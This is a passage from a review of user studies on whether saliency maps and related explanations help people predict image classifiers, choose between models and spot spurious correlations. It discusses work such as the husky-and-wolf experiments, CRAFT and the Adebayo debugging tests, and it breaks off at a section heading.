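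### The person as a meta-predictor

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this kind of test into a general measure of how useful an explanation is. They treat the person as a meta-predictor, a second predictor whose task is to predict the first. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\psi^{(K)}$ a person who has studied $K$ images together with the classifier's outputs and an explanation of each. Let $\psi^{(0)}$ be a person who has studied the same images and outputs without explanations. (The zero refers to the explanations; this person has seen just as many examples.) The utility of the explanations after $K$ examples is

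$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

where $x$ is a new image. A value of 1 means that the explanations made no difference, and a value below 1 means that people predicted the classifier better without them. Colin and colleagues measured utility after 5, 10 and 15 examples and combined the results into one score, the area under the curve. With three equally spaced measurements, this comes to roughly their average.

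For example, these are the results for Grad-CAM maps of a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves:

| Examples studied | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without maps | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy after training with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Utility-K | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

The average utility is 1.34. Because utility is a ratio, this represents a gain of about 21 percentage points in average accuracy, from 61.6% to 82.5%, rather than 34 points. The highest possible score also depends on how well people do without maps. A perfect meta-predictor would score 1.62 on the huskies and wolves task, but nobody could score above 1.33 on a task where people without maps are already right 75% of the time. This makes scores from different tasks hard to compare.

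During the test, participants saw the new image without a map, because a map could give away the answer. For example, if an attribution method drew a blue frame whenever the classifier answered "wolf", people could predict every answer without learning how the classifier works. Participants could look back at the five latest training examples, so that the result depended less on memory.

Colin and colleagues ran three tasks, each with about 240 people in eight groups. One group saw no maps, six saw maps from different attribution methods, and one saw control maps, which marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier. Each person studied five images, predicted the classifier's answer for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Of the 1,150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 723 passed the practice session, the quiz about the instructions and the attention checks.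 In the two animal tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so a person who always named the animal in the photograph would have scored 50%.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first task was to discover a bias. The network had learned to separate huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, as in a well-known earlier study of whether people would trust such a model. In the second task, the network distinguished leaves from two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae. Colin and colleagues chose families that people could not tell apart by leaf shape, so that participants had to learn from the network to look at veins or edges. The third task was to understand the errors of a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

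| Utility score | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over people without maps. Three methods helped with the huskies and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad helped with both. No method helped significantly with the foxes. The control maps never helped significantly, so the gains in the husky and leaf tasks came from what the maps showed about the network and not merely from having a colourful image to look at.

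Plain gradient maps were among the worst for huskies and the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature matters. A plain gradient map breaks up a large area of snow into scattered dots, and a viewer may not recognise that the dots stand for the whole background. To pick out a leaf's veins, the viewer needs fine detail, and a Grad-CAM map is too blurry to show it.

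### When both answers depend on the same place

Colin and colleagues attribute the poor result on the foxes to the maps showing which part of an image the network uses, but not what it uses in that part. Knowing the location is nearly enough to work out the rule if the network uses the snow for one answer and the grass for the other, but not if it uses the ears for both kinds of fox.

To check this explanation, they cut out the patches that each method marked most strongly and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using an automatic score that approximates human judgement. The fox patches scored between 0.38 and 0.41, and the husky and wolf patches between 0.24 and 0.31. Across methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the patches looked more alike.

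The results for the leaves fit this explanation less well. Patches from Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 there, slightly higher than any method scored with the foxes, yet those maps significantly improved people's predictions. There were also only three tasks, and they used different networks and different kinds of image, so something else about the foxes could explain the failure.

A better test is to add the missing information and see whether people improve. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) did this in *CRAFT* with the same three tasks and compared their results with those of Colin and colleagues. CRAFT breaks a network's internal activity into a small number of recurring patterns, called concepts. It shows crops from training photographs that illustrate each concept, estimates how much the concept matters to the prediction, and draws a separate map of where it occurs.

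CRAFT scored 1.53 with the huskies, well above Grad-CAM. A version that showed the crops without the maps still scored 1.38. With the leaves, CRAFT scored 1.15, about the same as the best saliency maps. But with the foxes it scored only 0.87, so showing people what the network responds to didn't solve the problem. The crops may not have shown the relevant difference between the foxes. The network's mistakes may also follow no rule simple enough to learn from 15 photographs, in which case no explanation of this kind would help.

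Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *VisionLogic* with 465 people, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their own method finds image regions where blurring switches off a feature the model used for its prediction. It scored 1.25 with huskies and wolves and 0.98 with foxes, where again no explanation beat the baseline.

More worryingly, CRAFT's utility score fell from 1.53 to 0.89 on huskies and wolves. The experiments used different versions of the image sets, which evidently changed how hard the tasks were. In the new experiment, people without explanations predicted the fox network's answers about 86% of the time, compared with 60% in the original. A utility score therefore depends on the images, the network and the participants as well as the method. Geng and colleagues also criticise the earlier statistics. Many people score close to 100%, so accuracy doesn't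 follow the bell curve that the standard tests assume, and the earlier papers did not report checking this.

### Whether more faithful maps teach people more

Colin and colleagues compared utility with the deletion score, a common automatic measure of faithfulness. It measures how quickly the class score falls as the pixels that a map marks as most important are hidden, a few at a time. The deletion score's relation to utility was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the most faithful by this measure. Two other faithfulness scores predicted utility no better. Simpler maps, which compress into smaller files, were more useful with the huskies, but the leaves showed no clear pattern.

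These comparisons can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because maps from different methods also differ in sharpness, detail and clutter. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They used line charts instead of photographs so people couldn't rely on what they knew about animals. Each chart contained random ups and downs plus one added peak or valley. A simulated AI assigned charts with a peak to class A and charts with a valley to class B. A heatmap marked a stretch of the line that overlapped the peak or valley by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on which of four groups of about 50 people saw it. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same.

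Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. They saw the heatmap throughout.

| Overlap with the true location | Accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Agreed that they understood how the AI works | Named the correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | not stated | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

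So people can learn less from a less faithful map, at least when nothing else can guide them. The decline was uneven. Accuracy was not meaningfully worse at 55% than at 70%, and the data were inconclusive on whether it was worse at 85% than at 100%. A new attribution method might therefore score higher on faithfulness without changing anything for the people who use it.

Of the 51 people shown a perfectly faithful heatmap, 23 got at least 80% of the test right, while many others stayed close to guessing. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. Only 12 of the 23 who predicted well could name the rule afterwards. The others may have learned to associate shapes with answers without being able to say how. That would be enough to predict this AI's next answer, but not to tell a colleague what the AI relies on.

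Baer and colleagues did not test a group without heatmaps, so the low accuracy at 70% and 55% could mean that those heatmaps contained too little information or that they distracted people from a feature they might otherwise have found.

### Maps that made guesses worse

*How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020) found that saliency maps made people worse at predicting a classifier's wrong answers. Mechanical Turk workers saw an ImageNet photograph with its correct label and read that an algorithm had misidentified it. They then tried to pick the algorithm's wrong answer from five options; the other four were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five maps of the photograph: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from extremal perturbation, which showed the most important 20%, 40% and 50% of the image.

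In the first experiment, workers chose the right option 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. This comparison was imprecise because the two conditions used different photographs and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was lower overall, but workers still did worse with maps (63%) than without (73%).

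Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the mistake (second experiment) | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong label looks similar | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| The network looked at only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It chose another object in the photograph | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
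| The "correct" label was itself doubtful | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the first row. When the wrong label looks like the object, a person can find it among four random labels by judging what the photograph resembles. Five maps with large areas blacked out may have distracted workers from this strategy. The small gains in the second and third rows are not significant, but they occur where one would expect a map to help, because the mistakes there depend on which part of the photograph the network used.

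Shen and Huang's experiment gives little evidence about whether people can learn a network's tendencies over time, so the drop for mistakes caused by the background need not contradict the husky results. Colin and colleagues' participants saw many examples from one network with one consistent bias, and could notice that the maps kept marking snow. Shen and Huang's workers saw a single photograph, such as a shower scene, and had to decide from its maps alone whether the room had misled the network. They could also see the maps while they guessed. Their task was therefore closer to the single-map tests.

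### Separating practice from the effect of the map

People get better at many tasks with practice, whether or not they see maps. In the leaf task, the group without maps improved from 70.1% after the first five examples to 78.6% after 15, while the SmoothGrad group improved from 83.0% to 86.3%. The maps gave people an early lead, which shrank from 13 points to 8. Because the group without maps improved more, a researcher who tested only the SmoothGrad group might have wrongly credited the maps with its gain of about three points. In the husky task, Grad-CAM's lead stayed at about 20 points throughout, which suggests that people would have taken much longer to notice the background bias from examples alone, if they noticed it at all. These session figures come from about 30 people per group answering seven questions each, so small changes between sessions mean little.

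Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show how to separate these effects. They write about algorithms that recommend decisions, but the same definitions work for saliency maps. Let $Y_t$ be average accuracy on the $t$-th image, and write 1 for each image that comes with a map and 0 for each that doesn't. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
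\text{immediate effect} &= Y_t(0,\dots,0,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)\\
\text{habituation effect} &= Y_t(1,\dots,1,1) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,1)\\
\text{skilling effect} &= Y_t(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_t(0,\dots,0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The immediate effect is the change when someone who has never seen a map is given one. The habituation effect is the further change from having seen maps throughout. The two add up to the global effect, the difference between always and never having maps. The skilling effect is the change that remains after the maps are taken away. In each comparison, both groups have seen the same number of images, so the effect of ordinary practice cancels out.

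Suppose that accuracy on the twentieth image is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Maps on the first 19 images | Map on image 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 56% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Yes | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is −4 points, because a first map confuses people. The habituation effect is +14 points, which makes the global effect +10, and the skilling effect is +6. A study would therefore correctly find that maps do harm if it showed each person one map, and that they help if it had a long training phase.

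The meta-predictor test comes close to measuring a skilling effect, since it trains people with maps and tests them without. Shen and Huang's experiments come closer to measuring the immediate effect, although in the second one 42 workers gave 1,000 answers with maps, so most of them had some practice. This difference in the effects measured could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, along with the differences in their tasks. That explanation is a guess, because neither study measured all the effects in the same people.

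If each image is randomly shown with or without a map, people apply what they learned from earlier maps to the images without one, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if they had never seen a map. Shen and Huang's first experiment had this problem, since 36 of its 45 workers answered both with and without maps. Wang and Baiocchi propose dividing people into groups instead. One group always gets help, one never does, some groups start getting it at different points, and others stop. Comparing the groups at any point gives all of the effects above.

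The new design needs many participants because each comparison uses only some of the groups. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, people increasingly agreed with the algorithm as they got used to it. The design needed at least about 175 participants to estimate the global effect more accurately than the coin toss when this tendency was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed took repeated exposure into account.

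## Deciding whether to release a model, and which one

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually starts with its accuracy on validation images, which are labelled images kept out of training. This accuracy can mislead if the model relies on a spurious signal, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. Validation images often contain the same spurious signals as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026), so the model scores well on them and does worse elsewhere.

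Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each profession from an image search engine. It did well on validation pictures from the same search but was only 82% accurate in a later test. Its Grad-CAM maps marked faces and hairstyles, and the search results turned out to show men in 78% of the doctor pictures and women in 93% of the nurse pictures. The researchers retrained the network with more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and it reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

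In this case, researchers who knew the method well read the maps. Two early experiments raised hopes that other people could also use maps to judge a model.

### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained the classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance.

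Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background as a clue the classifier used.

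| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The number who named the snow more than doubled, which is hard to account for unless the explanations helped. The fall in trust is weaker evidence. Most of the students distrusted the classifier from the start, and its two mistakes were already a clue that it relied on snow. A tester whose photographs showed wolves only in snow would not see such mistakes. No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so looking again or being asked twice may have caused some of the change. The students also never judged a sound classifier, so explanations that made people distrust every model would have done just as well on the trust question.

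Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a choice between two models, using text instead of images. Both models classified documents as being about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on newsgroup posts with many giveaways, such as authors' names, and the other on a version with many of these giveaways removed.

| | Trained on the original posts | Trained on the cleaned posts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other newsgroup posts | 94.0% | 88.6% |
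| Accuracy on web pages about religion | 57.3% | 69.0% |

The usual test would have led people to choose the model that does worse on web pages. Mechanical Turk workers instead saw which words mattered most to each model in six documents. They were good at picking the better model, especially when an algorithm chose documents that together covered the most important words. This method works because the same word appears in many documents. Image patches don't recur as neatly, and Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose images.

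### Two networks with the same answers

Selvaraju and colleagues gave 54 Mechanical Turk workers a similar choice using photographs. The two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, had mean average precision scores of 79.09 and 69.20 out of 100 on a set of everyday photographs. This score measures how well a network ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

The workers saw only photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. For each photograph, they saw the label and a map from each network, and rated which network seemed more reliable. A rating of 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 meant it was slightly more reliable, and 0 meant the two were equal. Negative ratings meant the same for AlexNet. The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation maps and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps.

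Since the labels were identical, the workers must have based their preference on the maps. But the experiment had only one pair of networks, and VGG-16's maps may have looked better for reasons mostly unrelated to its accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation result supports this suspicion, because that method's maps barely change when a network's weights are random, yet workers who saw them still preferred VGG-16. They may have been responding to the network's architecture more than to what it had learned.

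The same kind of preference can favor the wrong model. It did in a study by Bhusal and colleagues, where graduate students rated saliency maps from differently trained models without knowing which model each map came from.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, repeated the test with three ImageNet networks: Swin Transformer (84.1% accurate), VGG-16 (71.6%) and AlexNet (56.5%). Sixty people who were not AI experts saw five images on which all three networks gave the same answer, and used the maps to choose the network that would do best on new images. The researchers wanted to know whether people understood the maps, so they picked images for which the more accurate networks had the more sensible maps. They acknowledge that maps don't always contain information that helps with choosing a model.

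Even with these hand-picked images, one group with LIME maps chose correctly only 36% of the time, and 32% after studying explanations on their own for 15 more minutes. Guessing would give 33%. The group had only about five members, so these figures are very rough. Across the whole experiment, people did best with Grad-CAM, and those who could ask a specially trained chatbot about the explanations did better than those who studied alone. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) found a similar benefit from conversations with human experts. People can evidently learn to read maps better, but an experiment with hand-picked images can't show how often the better network has the better-looking map.

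### A dog classifier with four faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) studied the decision to release a model. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, most with some machine learning experience, and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that identified ten dog breeds.

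Testers saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the network's label and a saliency map. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Testers rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason by choosing one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

Adebayo and colleagues compared a sound model with four faulty ones. The faults come from the training data, the model's weights, or the images the model receives after training.

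| Fault | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Spurious background | They gave each breed its own background in the training photographs, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle |
| Wrong training labels | They replaced all the training labels with random ones |
| Re-initialised weights | They reset the last layer of the trained network to random numbers |
| Unfamiliar inputs | They showed the sound model breeds that it had never learned |

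Three of these faults are obvious from the network's predictions. With ten breeds, a network trained on random labels, or one with a random last layer, will be right about one time in ten. For an unfamiliar breed, every prediction is wrong, because the right breed isn't among the ten. The spurious background is harder to detect, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs. The network could use the background to give the right label, so the map was the main clue that something was wrong.

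The table gives the median rating for three of the models, with the mean in brackets where the paper states it.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious background | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains an error, since a median of 2 is impossible with a mean of 1.31 on this scale. The paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Either way, testers firmly rejected the model with wrong training labels and also rejected the other two models whose labels were visibly wrong.

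The testers' reasons show how they reached these decisions. For the three faults that produce wrong labels, they overwhelmingly cited the labels and rarely cited the maps. For the spurious background, most testers with each kind of map said it had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. For the sound model, 30% of testers with gradient maps and 40% with SmoothGrad said the map had highlighted the part they expected.

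When the labels were wrong, people judged mostly by them, which is sensible because a model that calls a beagle a pug can be rejected without a map. When the labels didn't reveal a fault, people relied on the maps, and with two of the three methods they rated the faulty model well below the sound one. The mean rating was 1.5 points lower with the gradient and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad.

Testers who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty model slightly higher on average than the sound one, and they seem to have been unsure about both.

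### The evidence in the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also checked, without any testers, whether the maps contained evidence of each fault. For the spurious background, they trained a smaller network on images of birds against sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. When they showed it only sky or bamboo, it gave the matching animal's label 97% of the time, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then used the similarity index SSIM to compare the method's maps with two reference maps. One marked the whole background evenly and left the animal blank. The other also left the animal blank but took its background shading from the method's map of the background without an animal, which makes a high score easier to reach.

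| Similarity to the reference (1 = identical) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even background | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Background with the method's own shading | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A map of random noise scored almost zero. Integrated Gradients scored at least as well as the other two methods on both measures, but it was the only one that did not lead testers to rate the faulty dog classifier below the sound one. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different networks and pictures. Still, this is another case where a method scored well on an automatic measure of faithfulness but did not help people decide.

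For other faults, the maps themselves contained little that a person could use. The researchers trained a network on images of birds and dogs, 10% of which had the wrong label. They compared its map for a mislabelled training image with the map from a network trained on the same image with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could hardly spot the mislabelled image from its map.

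Maps of unfamiliar inputs can look alike even when the numbers behind them are unrelated. The researchers computed gradient maps of clothing images from a network trained on clothing and from one trained on handwritten digits. The maps had a visual similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had a correlation of about 0.001. A person comparing the maps by eye cannot see that the rankings are unrelated.

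### Limited use or a real benefit?

Adebayo and colleagues are pessimistic about the testers' results, stressing that ratings for the spurious model varied widely and that some testers still recommended it. They conclude that even when a method can reveal a spurious signal, the people who use it may not make reliable decisions.

Müller counts the same study as evidence that maps help people detect bias, the kind of task for which the review finds the most consistent benefits. Citing the 2020 study and a blinded follow-up, Müller reports that people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a sound one. Müller also notes that the researchers themselves thought the maps had limited value, and describes the effects in the 2020 study as "relatively weak" in a table.

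The two readings partly address different questions. Müller asks whether maps move people's judgements in the right direction, and the ratings for the gradient and SmoothGrad are consistent with that. Adebayo and colleagues ask whether a company could rely on a tester's verdict. With either method, a company that went by the median rating of many testers would have released the sound model and held back the spurious one, but if it had relied on a single tester, it might well have released the spurious model.

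But the 2020 paper doesn't describe a no-map baseline, so its ratings can't establish that the maps caused the difference. Seeing a beagle in a canyon and a Yorkshire terrier in a bamboo forest might have made testers suspicious even without a map, particularly if the same backgrounds kept appearing. The reasons testers gave suggest that the maps mattered, though people don't always explain their own choices accurately.

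The testers' reliance on labels may also be specific to dog images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might behave differently in a task where they have no prior knowledge. Someone who can't recognise a disease on a scan can't judge whether a model's diagnoses look right, so they would have to rely on other evidence to decide whether to reject the model.

### A map designed to give away the answer

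If people make bad decisions using a saliency map, the attribution method may not have shown what they needed, or they may have misread the map. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to separate these two causes by using an oracle map drawn from the known answers. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience, excluded one who had misunderstood the directions, and divided the other 42 into seven groups. Each person did two tasks.

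In the first task, a company had to choose between two networks for detecting buses and trains. One had learned from correctly labelled photographs, and the other from photographs of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as buses and trains, so it was in effect a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions and confidence. They said which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images, and answered three questions about which one to deploy, depending on whether the company most wanted to avoid false alarms or missed vehicles.

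The second task, counterfactual simulation, used only the sound network. Participants saw an image, the network's prediction, and a copy of the image with a large blurred rectangle, as if from bad weather or a worn camera. They had to say whether the blur would change the prediction. They again studied 32 examples before answering 12 questions.

One group saw no maps. The others saw maps from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or the oracle, either with the examples only or with both the examples and the questions.

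For the first task, the researchers drew the oracle maps by simple rules:

- If a network detected a bus or train, its map marked a vehicle, or an arbitrary rectangle if there was no vehicle.
- If it detected none, its map marked some other object.
- If both networks gave the same answer, both maps marked the same object, more brightly for the more confident network.

The difference between the two maps therefore always showed which network was right, or more likely to be right. In the second task, the map marked a vehicle or a rectangle if the network had detected a bus or train, and was a random scatter if it had not. The scatter hinted that no blur would change a negative answer. This oracle showed how the network generally behaved, though it did not settle every question.

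| Accuracy | Choosing between networks | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

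None of the maps made a significant difference after a correction for the six comparisons in each task. The closest to significance was SmoothGrad with the questions in the first task, which lowered accuracy by 19 points (p = 0.010, with a threshold of 0.0083).

The groups, of five to seven people each, were too small to rule out useful gains. The paper's margins of error match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so the true margins are probably wider. Even if the answers were independent, a map would have needed to raise accuracy in the first task by roughly 20 points to have a good chance of passing the threshold. The oracle's gain of 8 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from about −5 to +21 points.

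Anyone who worked out the oracle's rules would have answered all 12 questions about single images correctly, and so scored at least 80% on the 15 questions even if they got every deployment question wrong. The group that had the oracle throughout averaged 75.6%, so at least some of its members can't have worked out the rules. The map already contained the answer, so their difficulty was in reading it, and a more faithful attribution method would not have fixed that.

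A saliency map might still help with this task. Nobody told participants the rules, which would fit in a few sentences, and people who knew them would presumably have done much better. Im and colleagues call the oracle an approximate upper bound on what saliency maps can contribute. It is an upper bound on the information in a map, but a map with less information might be easier to understand. The oracle results are best read as a limit on what people work out for themselves from 32 examples.

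### Describing a model and deciding about it

At the end of each task, participants described how they thought the networks worked. The oracle seems to have helped them do this in the first task. Five of the 12 people who saw it mentioned that one network responded to cars or other vehicles, compared with one of the six without maps and three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Yet the oracle group's choices were not clearly better. Im and colleagues suggest that other participants had also noticed this behaviour but did not think it worth mentioning.

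In the second task, the maps seem to have distracted people from a simple rule. If the network had found no bus or train in the original image, blurring never changed its answer. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this rule, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and four of the 12 with the oracle did. Even with such small groups, the gap between people without maps and those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM would be unlikely to arise by chance. One person with Grad-CAM maps wrote instead that the network "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

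Knowing the rule did not guarantee good predictions either. About half of the questions showed images without a bus or train. Someone who applied the rule to those and guessed on the rest would have scored about 75%. The group without maps scored 56.9%, even though nearly all of them had described the rule.

People also used maps differently depending on when they saw them. Of the 18 who had maps only with the examples, seven said they compared the new image with similar examples. Only one of the 18 who also had maps with the questions said so, and three described only reading the map in front of them. This may explain why accuracy with SmoothGrad in the first task was 80.0% when people had its maps only with the examples, but 48.9% when they also had them with the questions. That difference comes from 11 people and did not appear in the second task.

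## Finding a fault that nobody has named

The testers in the 2020 dog study could notice the fault because the photographs they judged had the misleading backgrounds. A tester in a company or hospital may not know which spurious signal to look for, and may have no images that contain it.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation can reveal a fault in this harder case. Its example is an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis on X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag that appears on some of the X-rays.

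### Planting a fault and checking that the model uses it

The researchers trained networks for three tasks: assigning a hand X-ray to one of five age groups, grading arthritis on a knee X-ray from 0 to 4, and naming one of ten dog breeds. To produce faulty networks, they added a signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, they added the signal to images in the "pre-puberty" group, so a network trained with the tag, for example, could learn to answer "pre-puberty" whenever the tag appeared.

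A network might ignore the tag and learn from the bones anyway, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. Let $x$ be an image without the signal, $x^+$ the same image with the signal added, and $j$ the class that carried the signal in training. For a network $f$, the score is

$$P\big(f(x^+) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

For example, if a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and pasting the tag onto each image changes 180 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and sound if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They excluded networks between these thresholds, although a real classifier might well rely on a tag for some images and not for others.

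### Comparing maps from faulty and sound models

Write $E_F(x)$ for the map of a faulty model on image $x$, $E_S(x)$ for the map of a sound model, and $G$ for a ground-truth map that marks only the signal. With SSIM, the index of how alike two images look, the study's measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{K-SSD} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_F(x^+),\, G\big)\\
\text{CCM} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_F(x),\, E_S(x)\big)\\
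\text{FAM} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_S(x^+),\, E_F(x^+)\big)\\
\text{FAM-GT} &= \mathrm{SSIM}\big(E_S(x^+),\, G\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) applies when a tester who knows about the tag looks at an image that has one. Its value should be high.

The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) applies when the tester has only clean images, meaning images without the signal. It should be low, because if both models give the same map for a clean image, the tester cannot detect the fault from the faulty model's map.

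FAM, the false alarm measure, should also be low. If it is high, a sound model's map looks like a faulty model's, and the tester may reject a model that ignores the tag. The FAM-GT variant compares the sound model's map directly with the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues read an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag. "Gradient methods" refers to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, whose scores were close.

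| | K-SSD | CCM | FAM | FAM-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient methods | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.56 |
| Hands, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees, gradient methods | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.41–0.48 |
| Knees, Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, gradient methods | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.73–0.77 |
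| Dogs, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

When an image contained a tag, a faulty model's maps marked it, most clearly with Guided Backpropagation. Results were similar for the stripes but not for the blurred background. K-SSD for the blur was between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks, so even a tester who suspected the blur would have found little sign of it in the maps. A blur covers a large area and removes detail, so there is no distinct object for a map to outline.

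The other explanations also depended on knowing what to look for. TCAV, which scores how much a chosen concept affects a model's prediction of a class, detected the tag when the researchers tested "tag" as a concept. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, the scores for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. An automatic method of proposing concepts might have removed the need to know the fault in advance, but the one they tried, which cuts images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

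Influential training examples are the training images that most affect the model's error on a given test image. For an X-ray with a tag, the faulty model's most influential examples also had tags, but to find the fault, a tester would have to choose a tagged X-ray and notice the pattern. A common quality score for this method is the share of influential examples that belong to the test image's class. That share went up when the model was faulty, so a tester who relied on it would have trusted the faulty model more.

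### A bright tag on a sound model

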